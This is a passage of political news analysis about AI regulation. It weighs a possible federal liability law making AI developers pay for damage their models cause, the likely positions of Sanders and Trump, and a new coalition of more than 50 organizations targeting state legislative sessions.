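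A liability law is probably the best candidate for a larger agreement. It could make developers pay for damage their models cause, protect stronger state laws, and leave out a new department, public ownership and China. Sanders would find it too weak but would have little reason to vote against it. Trump could still veto it, and the populists can't promise his support. A source familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody at Humans First has any influence in the White House.

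The alliance may do better in the states. At the assembly, more than 50 organizations launched a coalition aimed at the legislative sessions that begin in January, according to the World Socialist Web Site. State legislators don't have to settle policy on China or create a federal department, and a governor can sign their bills without Trump's approval. In Republican states, they may still face the kind of pressure the White House applied before Utah's transparency bill failed.
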